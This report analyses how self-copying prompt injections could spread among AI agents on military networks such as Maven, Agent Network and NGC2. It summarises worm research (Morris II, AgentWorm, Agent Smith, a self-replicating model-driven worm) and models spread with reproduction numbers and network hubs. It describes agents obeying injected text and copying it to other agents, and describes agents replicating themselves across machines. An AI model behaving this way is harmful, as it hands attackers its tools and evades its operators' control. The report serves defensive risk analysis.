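# Self-copying prompt injection in networks of military AI agents

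## What a self-copying instruction is, and how it differs from other worms

A prompt injection is text that an AI system takes in as data and then follows as an instruction. Most injections take effect once, in the system that read them. A self-copying injection also makes that system repeat the text in something it writes, such as an e-mail, a report or a database entry. Another AI system that reads this output can then follow the injection and copy it again. This resembles the spread of a computer worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine.

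This matters to armed forces because they are putting AI systems on the networks that carry their sensor reports, plans and orders. In August 2026 DefenseScoop quoted Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, on a project to let AI agents respond to intruders on Army networks, at first with a human operator and perhaps later without one.

### Agents and their context

An agent is a language model that can use tools, keep notes and send messages to carry out a task. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Because the model can only produce text, it relies on ordinary software to act. When its output names a tool and gives the details needed to run it, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes the next step.

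A model's context is all the text it is given when it produces its next output. For a working agent, this includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls, the agent's own notes, and any messages or documents the task has brought in. The model remembers earlier work only through what the software puts back into its context, so a sentence the agent saved in its notes on Monday can affect what it does on Friday.

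An organisation's files will not all fit into a model's context. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and pastes the best matches into the context before the model writes. This lets the model use facts that were not in its training data, but it also gives anyone who can get a document into the store some chance of getting text into the model's context.

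### Why a model can mistake data for an order

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an everyday example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. The model should judge this text as part of the CV, but it follows the instruction and the applicant gets through.

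That is an indirect prompt injection. The applicant wrote something that the recruiter's system would later read, and never used the system directly. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model, for instance in a chat window. *AgentWorm* (2026), which describes a self-copying attack on civilian agents, treats the indirect form as a fundamental vulnerability of language models with tools. The indirect form also matters most for a military network, because an enemy will seldom be able to type into a headquarters' systems but may well manage to get a sentence into something that the headquarters reads.

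Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form's name field, for example, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value to the database separately so that it never treats the value as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they have no separate place for commands. The recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can mark which part is data and train the model to give that part less weight, which makes an attack harder but not impossible.

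Researchers have tried to measure how well models separate instructions from data. The usual test gives a model a task and data to work on, then adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, either among the instructions or inside the data. A model with perfect separation would carry out the probe in the first position and ignore it in the second. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced this measure, tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling the two apart. Rewording the prompts did not fix this, and further training did not fix it without making the models noticeably worse at their work.

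Those nine models are old, and their scores are only of historical interest, but the underlying design has lasted longer. *ASIDE* (2025) attempts to build the separation into the model's architecture, and its evaluation uses the same kind of test, with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. If such work succeeded, the problem might shrink to something like SQL injection. David C doubts it, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. This is an expert's judgement based on how the models work, and it has not been proved.

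His advice is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, one with real powers that a stranger can talk it into using. At worst, then, an attacker who gets text into an agent's context gains only the use of that agent's tools. If the agent can only score CVs, the attacker can only make it score them wrongly. But if it can write to a shared database, the attacker could have it copy the instruction there, where other agents may read it.

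### From one reader to the next

Suppose the recruiter's model writes a short summary of each candidate into a database, and a second agent reads those summaries to arrange interviews. If the hidden line contains only a request for approval, the harm is limited to one bad score. If it also gets the model to copy the line into the summary, the second agent reads it too, and whatever that agent writes can carry the line to other agents.

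A self-replicating prompt is an injected instruction that makes a model reproduce the instruction in its own output. It becomes an injection worm once it moves from agent to agent without further help from the attacker. The payload is whatever the instruction makes an agent do besides copying it, which here is approving the candidate. A carrier is any file, memory, message or entry that holds the text until an agent reads it, such as the summary in the database. A hop is the worm's passage from an infected agent to a new one.

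The instruction can spread without a software flaw in the usual sense, because the first agent has permission to write summaries and the second has permission to read them. But any hop can fail. The first agent's model may paraphrase the instruction and lose the part that causes it to be copied. The second agent may never fetch the summary, or its model may process the instruction without following it. An agent whose only output is a number can't pass the text on.

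An injection can also persist without spreading. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) separates recursive injection, in which a model generates further prompts that compromise its own later behaviour, from autonomous propagation, in which the text crosses into other systems. An agent that poisons its own private notes creates a problem for its owner, but if it keeps those notes in a folder that other agents read, the injection can spread to them.

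### Code worms, model-driven worms and injection worms

Some writers use "AI worm" to mean text that agents copy, and others use it to mean malware that contains a language model. Both differ from the classic code worm, which needs no AI.

The best-known code worm is the Morris worm, named after its author. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, dates its release to the evening of 2 November 1988, when the Internet linked somewhat more than 60,000 computers. Spafford explains that the worm used flaws in the utility programs of certain versions of Unix to break into machines and copy itself, and it reached thousands of them. According to GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, it kept recopying itself on the machines it had entered and so used up their resources. A code worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so it can't spread further once administrators have repaired the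 flaws those methods rely on.

A model-driven worm works out how to break into each machine as it spreads. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one and released it on an isolated test network of 33 virtual machines (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 preprint led from the University of Toronto). The worm is an agent in the sense above, with a language model at its core, a memory that stores its findings as text, and tools for working on other machines. It scans the network, picks a machine, studies what is running there, guesses at a weak point and tries to get in. If it succeeds, it installs a copy of itself, which repeats the process from there. Anybody can download the model and run it on a single graphics processor, so no AI company can cut the worm off. By design, captured machines with suitable processors run the model for those that lack them.

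In fifteen runs of seven days each, the worm gained administrator-level access to 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. Individual break-in attempts succeeded only 44% of the time, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code, but other copies kept retrying the same machine. Guan and colleagues also included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm's software used retrieval-augmented generation to add published advisories to the model's context. The worm took full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

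(The preprint also gives the share of the network that the worm exploited as 73.8%. But 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure is what comes out if one divides by 31.3, the average number of flaws that the worm identified.)

These numbers are striking for a small model, but the network was very easy to attack. The researchers had planted at least one usable flaw on every machine, and there was no antivirus software or active defence, so the 62% does not estimate how the worm would do on a real company's network, let alone a military one. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this. The main runs also used a shared pool of processors, so they did not test whether the worm could set up its model on captured hardware; in a separate test, that worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the experiment as stronger evidence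 of adaptation than of covert operation, and notes that dividing up the network, revoking stolen credentials and patching would still break the worm's paths. Another group had shown the same capability a month earlier, when Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had models break into vulnerable machines and install working copies.

The Toronto worm brings its own AI model and could spread through a network with no other AI on it, whereas an injection worm is only text and depends on models that the victim is already running. Guan and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that in prompt-borne worms the model is "primarily the propagation environment or target". Their example is Morris II, a self-replicating prompt that spread among e-mail assistants in an experiment. Despite its name, it has little in common with the Morris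 worm of 1988.

Defenders counter a code worm by repairing the flaw it exploits. Repairs also help against a model-driven worm, though it may find another way in. An injection worm does not alter the machines themselves. Its copies are sentences in stored documents and messages, so they remain after someone restarts the agent or reinstalls its software.

### Where ECHOTRIBBLE belongs

ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army programme that the press reported on in October 2026, is easy to confuse with self-copying prompt injection. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* describes it as an Army Cyber Command project for agents that would enter an adversary's network, find a target, disable or delete it, and then erase themselves. A presentation to vendors in June described an agent that would start on a laptop, discover other devices on the same network and make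 versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* likens the agents to computer worms. It reports that the programme is at an early prototyping stage and that 65 technical papers from vendors were cut to five in October. Both articles are second-hand accounts based on documents that The Intercept obtained. It is not publicly known whether a working tool exists.

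On that description, ECHOTRIBBLE appears to be a model-driven worm, or the plan for one, though both outlets write of "AI agents" without naming a language model. It is not prompt injection, because it copies software that runs on each device it enters and takes its orders from the Army. The plan does not require the iPad's owner to have any AI system. An agent could also break in and then leave poisoned text for the victim's own AI assistants to read, but neither outlet reports this.

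### The military setting

A shared data layer, or data fabric, is the common store and message system through which separate military systems read each other's data. A combat cloud is a network that lets aircraft, ships, ground units and headquarters share sensor data and tasks through such a layer. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform, which soldiers tested in staged combat in 2026, brings together more than 40 applications. It could become one of the military's most attractive targets for hackers, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The U.S. Army's *CSC2 ‘Breaks Out’ at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak* describes the wider aim as letting sensors, weapons and command systems "share data in real time", including systems that have usually worked in isolation.

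A self-replicating prompt in a poisoned input read by one unit's agent could spread to other units' agents through a shared data layer, which engineers build so that one unit can read what another has written. It can spread this way only if the units at both ends have agents that read and write free text, not just coordinates and codes, and the model at each hop follows the instruction.

No public experiment has settled whether self-copying instructions would spread through a real combat cloud. Researchers have developed theory about when copied text spreads and when it dies out, run laboratory experiments on agents that pass text to each other, and tested defences. Some observations also come from commercial products and public agent networks. Military networks have had outbreaks of ordinary malware, and analysts have written scenarios that follow a false report from a sensor to a weapon.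 The experiments used mainly civilian agents, such as e-mail assistants. Any agent built on the same kind of model, military or civilian, also lacks a firm boundary between data and instructions. But the infection rates from these experiments apply much less well to military agents, because they depend on what each agent reads, where it can write and who checks its output.

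## The agent networks and shared data systems that armed forces are fielding

A self-copying instruction can spread only where one agent reads what another has written. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, has published a fair amount about the systems it is connecting, but much less about what the agents in them may read and write. Its Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform, is already widely used. Agent Network, a project to link AI agents that advise commanders, is only months old. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control is moving from prototype to regular delivery.

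### Agent Network

The Department of War (2026) listed seven "pace-setting" projects in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. One of them, Agent Network, was to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The first demonstration of each project was due within six months.

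The Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before that deadline. Its Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into options for a commander within seconds. The technology comes from Palantir, the data company behind Maven, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. According to the release, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and commanders stay in charge of every decision.

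Officials told MeriTalk that their overall goal was to offer agents through a common network so that units would not have to build stand-alone tools. They said they would start with military decision-making and predictive targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, calls it "an interoperable network of AI agents", which suggests that agents from different makers will work together. Neither the release nor the January strategy explains how they would do so.

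It is unclear how much of this works today. Stanley also spoke of "warfighting AI at operational scale", but the release describes most of the benefits in the future tense and doesn't say how many agents or users there are. Until the Pentagon publishes more, Agent Network is best treated as a plan, some parts of which already work.

The promised human authority would do more to limit what an infected agent could achieve than to stop the infection from spreading. A commander who must approve a strike can reject a bad option, but several agents may have read and summarised the material before it reaches the commander, and the release describes no human check on those earlier steps.

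### Maven Smart System

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video automatically. Google, the first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account of the present platform. Maven shows data from many sensors on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces. A user can pick a target that the software has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since.

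The number of people using Maven has also grown, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said on 22 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of that growth came during the war with Iran, when, according to Stanley, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Pentagon's AI chief says the platform has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

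In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that in August an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options". It is unclear whether Maven met the deadline. Its formal status makes little difference to the spread of injections, because every combatant command was already using the platform by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

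Maven contains agents. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation and found three relevant tools. Maven Threads lets users work on documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio gives them interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets people who can't program build and release functions that run on a language model. In a demonstration that Palantir published in March 2026, Maven passed detections from drone sensors to an agent, which suggested next steps. Army units are also building their own tools. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that his team works alongside units and builds tools on Maven and two other platforms (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*).

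The demonstration is good evidence that agents run inside Maven and read its data. It is weaker evidence that they read each other's output, because it ends with an agent giving advice to a person.

As of CSIS's account, all of Maven's language-model functions had run on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Relying on one model would make it easier for an injection worm to spread, since wording that one copy follows will probably work on other copies too. That arrangement is now ending. After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks. CSIS could not establish which of these, if any, Maven will use.

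A mixture of models might slow a worm. But the January strategy requires vendors to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release. Testing how well one model resists injections reveals little about how well its successor will, so testers would have to test each new model from scratch, and quickly.

### Next Generation Command and Control

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) links the U.S. Army's soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders through a common data layer that includes Palantir software. The Army planned a division-sized mock battle in July 2026 as the last big test before moving from prototypes to regular delivery. On 5 October, the defence technology company Anduril announced an NGC2 award of up to $1.8 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*.

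On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo warning that an early version of NGC2 "exhibits critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2025) also quotes Chiulli as saying "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

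The Army did not dispute that the problems had existed. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer, said the Army had worked with the developer to triage and mitigate the vulnerabilities (Collins, 2025). Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Neither reply included test results, so outsiders can't check how completely the fixes worked. An official told Axios that by August 2026 the Army required every application to pass code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before operational use, and that security teams kept scanning the software afterward.

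Two of Chiulli's complaints, about access controls and user activity logs, would matter a great deal if a self-copying injection were spreading. Access controls determine which agents can reach a poisoned entry. Activity logs would let investigators work out who had copied it, provided that agents leave the same records as people. Code scans would help much less, because they look for flaws in software, and an injection can arrive months later in a report that a sound application passes on.

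It is also unclear whether NGC2 has language-model agents yet. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes a market research event at which companies and Army offices discussed which AI capabilities to pursue first. This suggests the work is at an early stage. If NGC2 carries text but has no agents that act on it, injected text could sit in the data layer without spreading, at least until somebody connects an agent.

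### Agents on office and cyber networks

The largest number of military agents may be on ordinary office networks. Pentagon staff have used simple building tools to create more than 100,000 agents on unclassified networks, mostly for routine paperwork, according to Williams in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*. These agents handle about 25,000 sessions a day, so at least three quarters of them are idle on an average day, and the total is a poor measure of how much agents interact.

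But the number of agents does make them hard to supervise. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a Pentagon intelligence security official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and thought that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. The official does not work on Agent Network and was speaking about agents across the department. This is one anonymous person's view, though their security job gives it some weight.

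Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, has moved more carefully. It began developing agents for a handful of roles in April 2026 under a group called Task Force Lexington, and has since planned an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the commander, said in October that a human was still checking all of the agents' work and that his staff decide task by task what an agent may do alone (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*). A person who reads every output could catch an instruction being copied from one report to another. But the command intends to give the agents more freedom, and people will check less of their work as it does.

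### Europe and China

The Future Combat Air System is a French, German and Spanish programme to develop a new fighter aircraft, drones to accompany it, and a combat cloud to link them with other forces. The partners aimed to bring it into service around 2040, so its combat cloud is still planned rather than fielded.

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A year later, Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's Joint Force Command Norfolk, said that NATO was rolling it out across the alliance and that his headquarters would begin integrating it in April or May 2026, as Rozouvan reported in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*. Neither article covers whether the NATO version includes the agent tools that CSIS found in the American one, or how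 much text passes between the two versions.

Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of procurement requests from China's People's Liberation Army and published their findings in February 2026. According to a summary by Tom's Hardware, the army was seeking AI systems to support decisions, counter US naval forces and manipulate information. The requests show what the army wanted to buy, but not whether suppliers delivered the systems or whether the systems contain agents that read one another's text.

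### What outside text gets in

Maven takes in about 6 million pages of text a day, according to defence officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). That is roughly 70 pages a second, so software has to read most of the text before any person does, if a person ever does.

The officials did not break that figure down by origin, but Maven's sources include signals intelligence, which is collected from other parties' transmissions. An enemy who expects US forces to intercept a message could put an injected instruction in it. It is not public whether Maven's agents ever read the words of an intercept or only an analyst's summary, which may leave out the injected instruction.

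Injected prompts can also enter through documents, since Maven Threads works on whatever a user uploads. A staff officer might upload a captured manual or a supplier's report without knowing what it contains.

Reports from friendly units are a third possible route for an injected prompt. The Marine Corps now files its situation reports, the regular accounts of what a unit is doing and facing, through a Maven application. Marines write these reports themselves, so an enemy would need to get its wording quoted in one. Reports do quote people, but this is harder than sending a message to be intercepted.

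The Pentagon describes what Agent Network's agents read only as "defense intelligence and operational systems", which could cover all of the above. NGC2 takes in data from soldiers, vehicles and sensors, and public accounts don't distinguish free text from numerical data.

### What agents may write

Sources give the least information about whether an agent can save text where other agents will later find it. Neither the Agent Network release nor CSIS's account of Maven says whether this is possible. Some reports suggest that agents already write things that people and other systems read.

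Hetrick's task force built a Spot Report Agent for the White House group overseeing security at the football World Cup, working with the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military. A spot report is a short message about something just observed. The agent cut reporting time from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. MeriTalk does not report whether a person read each message before it went out, but 90 seconds leaves little time for a careful look.

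Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses US satellite imagery, said in March 2026 that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. He said "no human hands" would take part in the template or in sending it out. It is not clear whether the service started on time. If it did, Maven has at least one channel that sends commanders machine-written intelligence nobody has checked. Whitworth did not specify that a language model would write it, and his word "template" suggests fixed fields, which would leave less room for an injected sentence.

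Maven also has a disclosure tool that helps staff decide what they may share with other countries. The tool uses a language model to search the rules and automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. It could therefore send out a poisoned paragraph in a product that staff had cleared for release. The language model wouldn't have to copy anything, because ordinary software would send the text.

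Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, in May 2026 that parts of the platform could connect sensor to weapon once a human had approved the target (Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). They were describing what the software can do, including in trials, not what any force has authorised.

### Who reads the shared store

People's access to Maven is widening fast. Until October 2026, only certain Marine Corps commands had licences, and only on one network for secret information. Since 1 October, Marines at every level can get accounts on any network they have permission to use. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous source as saying that this covers the unclassified, secret and top secret versions. There is no public information on how many agents have access,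 or on whether an agent can read everything its user can.

Keeping a separate network for each level of secrecy makes it harder for any worm to spread. An infected agent on an unclassified office network can't write directly into a secret store, so a person or another system has to carry the text across. The January strategy is meant to make such transfers easier. It requires every part of the department to maintain catalogues of its data at all levels of classification, including how to access it. The Chief Digital and AI Office can direct the release of any data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and an office that refuses a request has seven days to justify the refusal. The strategy also lists "cross-domain data access" as something to speed up. A new board can waive requirements that are not set by law, and the strategy lists testing and security authorisation among the possible "blockers".

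None of this gives an agent permission to write anywhere, but it does mean that the Pentagon is trying to reduce barriers to data sharing that might contain an outbreak, for reasons unrelated to worms. Those barriers have been hard to reduce. In April 2025 GAO criticised restrictive data rules and the lack of a framework for the Pentagon's wider plan to connect its sensors and weapons. In August 2026 DefenseScoop's sources cautioned that the department had disclosed little to show Maven moving beyond "fragmented deployments". An infection might well stop at the edge of one command because the data is not shared beyond it.

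### How agents exchange messages

The January strategy requires program managers to use open interfaces, so that one company's component can connect to another's. An open interface can carry tightly defined fields or whole paragraphs of text, and neither the strategy nor the Agent Network release specifies which.

In Palantir's demonstrations of Maven, an external AI system sent object detections into the platform, where agents made them available for questions in ordinary language. A detection is probably little more than a label, a position and a time, which leaves hardly any room for an instruction. The agents' answers, however, are free text. A worm could spread through them if Maven stores them and other agents retrieve them, but not if they are deleted when the user closes the window. Palantir has not published which happens.

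## When a copied instruction spreads and when it dies out

Even if agents on a military network save their answers where other agents will find them, an instruction copied this way may disappear after a hop or two. Whether it spreads depends on how reliably each agent reproduces it and how many other agents read the result. Epidemiologists combine two similar quantities into the reproduction number.

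### What counts as a copy

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) formally defines replication for Morris II, an experimental worm for e-mail assistants. It divides a self-replicating prompt into three parts: wording that gets the model to obey, an instruction to repeat the input in the output, and the payload. The prompt replicates if the model's output contains all three parts, whatever harmless text surrounds them, and if the same holds each time an output becomes the next model's input.

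Besides replicating, a worm's text must get into the new victim's database, and the software must retrieve it when the victim's assistant writes something. The systems that Cohen and colleagues had in mind store incoming messages automatically, which completes the first step. Retrieval depends partly on the message's topic, so a prompt hidden in a message about parking permits may not spread if nobody's assistant ever looks up parking permits.

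*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes a sequence of three events for agents that keep files. First, an agent saves text that an attacker has influenced (a tainted write). Software later puts that text into a model's context (an exposed read). The model then does something consequential, such as changing a configuration file or messaging another agent. A poisoned file does no harm while only a backup program reads it, and little harm if the model that reads it can't do anything risky.

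Zha and Wang argue that an agent's reading can be more dangerous than its writing, because what it reads can change what it does next. Security specialists usually worry that reading will leak secrets and that writing will corrupt a system. If Zha and Wang are right, the Pentagon's drive to let more systems read the same data adds to the risk even if no agent gains new permission to write.

The two papers differ on how exact a copy has to be. Cohen and colleagues require the three parts to be preserved, while Zha and Wang also count a reworded version that has the same effect. A paraphrase can lose the copying instruction, and it can also make the text sound less authoritative. Paraphrasing is probably an obstacle to spread on a military network, where each headquarters condenses the reports it receives. But Zha and Wang built a system that searches for wording able to survive summaries,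 so it would be unwise to rely on paraphrasing as a defense.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number R is the average number of other agents that one infected agent infects. In its simplest form, R = c × p, where c is the number of agents that read an infected agent's output before somebody cleans it up, and p is the chance that each reader becomes infected and passes on a working copy. An outbreak can grow if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1.

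The worked examples that follow are illustrations, not military estimates. Nobody has published c or p for a military network.

Suppose p is 0.2, so that one reader in five passes on a working copy. R is then exactly 1 with five readers, 1.2 with six and 2 with ten. In the ten-reader case, a defender could stop the growth by closing more than half of the links that carry free text, which would bring c below five. Making the agents slightly more than twice as hard to infect would also work, since ten readers with p just under 0.1 give an R just under 1.

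R is an average, so luck matters a lot at the start. With ten readers and p at 0.2, an outbreak that begins with one agent still dies out about 16% of the time, if each reader's response is independent of the others. Even when R is below 1, an instruction can reach several agents. With four readers and the same p, R is 0.8, and an outbreak that begins with one agent infects an average of five, including the first, before it ends. That could be enough for an attacker who only wants to reach one particular planning agent.

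Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, checked the multiplication with six copies of the model grok-4.3. They planted a false claim in one copy and counted how many neighbours accepted it. On average, 0.667 of two neighbours, 1.333 of four and 1.667 of five did, or one third each time. The experiment tested only the arithmetic, because the claims did not copy themselves and the prompts gave each agent reliability scores that effectively determined whether it should believe its neighbour.

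*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives a more realistic estimate. It simulated people whose AI assistants read and write shared files. In groups of 30, each assistant infected early on infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Each figure is based on three runs and at most 30 early infections. Infected assistants sent their files to an outside server that put a clean copy of the prompt back in, which helped the attack spread. R would probably be lower in a network with no route to such a server.

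### Chains and branches

*AgentWorm*'s attacks succeeded 63% of the time, averaged over five models. If each hop independently succeeds at that rate, five hops in a row succeed only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵). A worm that passes from each agent to only one other would then infect an average of 0.63 new agents per infected agent (R = 0.63) and soon die out.

If three agents read each agent's messages, the same 63% chance of success per hop produces an R of about 1.9. An injection still survives any given five-hop route only 10% of the time, but there are now 243 such routes, and on average about 24 of them succeed. So a test in which an injection rarely survives five hops along one line is weak evidence of how it would spread in a network where several agents read each message.

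### Infection and recovery

These examples leave out agents that recover. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, included recovery in a model of agents that chat in pairs. In each round, software pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asks a question while the other answers. An infected questioner infects a clean answerer with probability β, and an infected agent recovers with probability γ. If x is the share of agents infected, it changes over time according to

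dx/dt = βx(1 − x)/2 − γx

The first term counts new infections. In it, x(1 − x) is the chance that an infected questioner meets a clean answerer, and this is divided by two because there are half as many pairs as agents. The second term counts recoveries.

If β is greater than 2γ, the infection spreads until it settles at a share of 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise it dies out. This condition is the same as R > 1. An infected agent stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average and asks the questions in half of them, so c is 1/(2γ), p is β, and R is β/(2γ). With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, R is 4 and the infection settles at 75% of agents. Raising γ to 0.4 would lower R to 1, which is just enough to make the infection die out.

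Above the threshold, a larger population hardly slows the infection. Gu and colleagues calculate that if every exposure infects an agent and no agent recovers, the infection needs only about 14 more rounds to reach a billion agents than to reach a million. They also simulated a million agents running LLaVA-1.5, an early model that reads images as well as text, and a single poisoned image reached almost all of them in 27 to 31 rounds. That simulation was close to a worst case because every agent ran the same model and could interact with any other.

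The model separates carrying the infection from behaving harmfully, and only carrying it affects the threshold. A defence that blocks the harmful behaviour but not the copying would therefore make an infected network look healthy without slowing the spread.

An infected agent recovers only if something removes the copied instruction. In *Agent Smith*, old images drop out of an agent's limited album as new ones arrive. In *AgentWorm*, the injected text sat in a configuration file that agents never corrected on their own, so the recovery rate γ depended entirely on people or software removing it, and therefore on how soon anyone noticed it. *AgentWorm* projects its results onto 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. If clean-up clears 5% of infections per cycle, about 95% of agents end up infected even with the most resistant model. If it clears 50%, between 37% and 58% do.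 In its projections, the outbreak dies out only when each agent has a single contact and clean-up clears half of the infections each cycle.

*AgentWorm* concludes that frequent clean-up alone can't prevent an outbreak, but its equations don't support a claim that strong. In those equations, the threshold for preventing an outbreak is a clearance rate of about 67% per cycle for the most resistant model and about 81% for the least resistant. Those rates would be hard to reach if a cycle lasts minutes, but perhaps not if it lasts a day.

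### Chains, hierarchies and shared stores

In a one-way chain, each agent has one reader, so R equals p and can't exceed 1. The worm may still reach the end of a short chain, but it does not multiply.

In a hierarchy, a copied instruction spreads much more widely downward than upward. Suppose each headquarters has ten subordinate units, there are three levels below the top, and p is again 0.2. A poisoned report from the bottom must pass three hops, each with a single reader, and reaches the top less than 1% of the time. A poisoned order from the top infects an average of two agents at the next level, then four, then eight. The agents whose text flows down to many units therefore need the most protection, although a worm that enters in a field report will seldom reach them.

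In a shared store that everyone reads, c could be the whole network. With 100 agents, any p above about 1% would then be enough for growth. Real agents retrieve only some of what is stored, and how much they read limits the average c. If 100 agents each read 20 agent-written entries a day, the average agent's entries get 20 reads a day, however large the store is. Niu and colleagues prove a similar result for messages, showing that adding links does not change R if every sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its recipients. A shared store becomes more dangerous when agents read more, or when many of them read the same few entries.

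The second possibility is the subject of a well-known result about hubs, which are members of a network with far more links than the rest. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, starts with a network in which all members have roughly the same number of links. In such a network, an infection persists only if its spreading rate (the infection rate divided by the recovery rate) exceeds 1 divided by the average number of links. With six links each, that threshold is about 0.17.

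*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* examines networks in which most members have few links and a small number have a great many. It finds that such a network, if large enough, has no threshold. Even a weak infection survives because it keeps reaching hubs that pass it on to many others, though it may survive at a very low level. For a network averaging six links per member, the paper's formula gives about 7% infected at a spreading rate of 0.1 and about 0.25% at 0.05. This would explain why computer viruses recorded from 1996 to 2000 lingered for months after antivirus software could remove them, yet infected only a tiny fraction of machines.

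Military networks are finite, and *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* notes that May and Lloyd showed that a scale-free network of limited size does have a threshold above zero. Hubs still lower it a lot. The standard approximation for the threshold is the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links. For a network of 100 agents, where 95 have two links each and five have 40, this gives about 0.05. If the same links were spread evenly across all 100 agents, the threshold would be about 0.26.

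Protecting agents at random is therefore a poor use of effort. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani find that randomly immunising even an unrealistically large share of a scale-free network fails to stop an epidemic. They also find that a successful strategy has to exploit the fact that some nodes have far more links than others, for instance by immunising the most connected nodes, the hubs, first.

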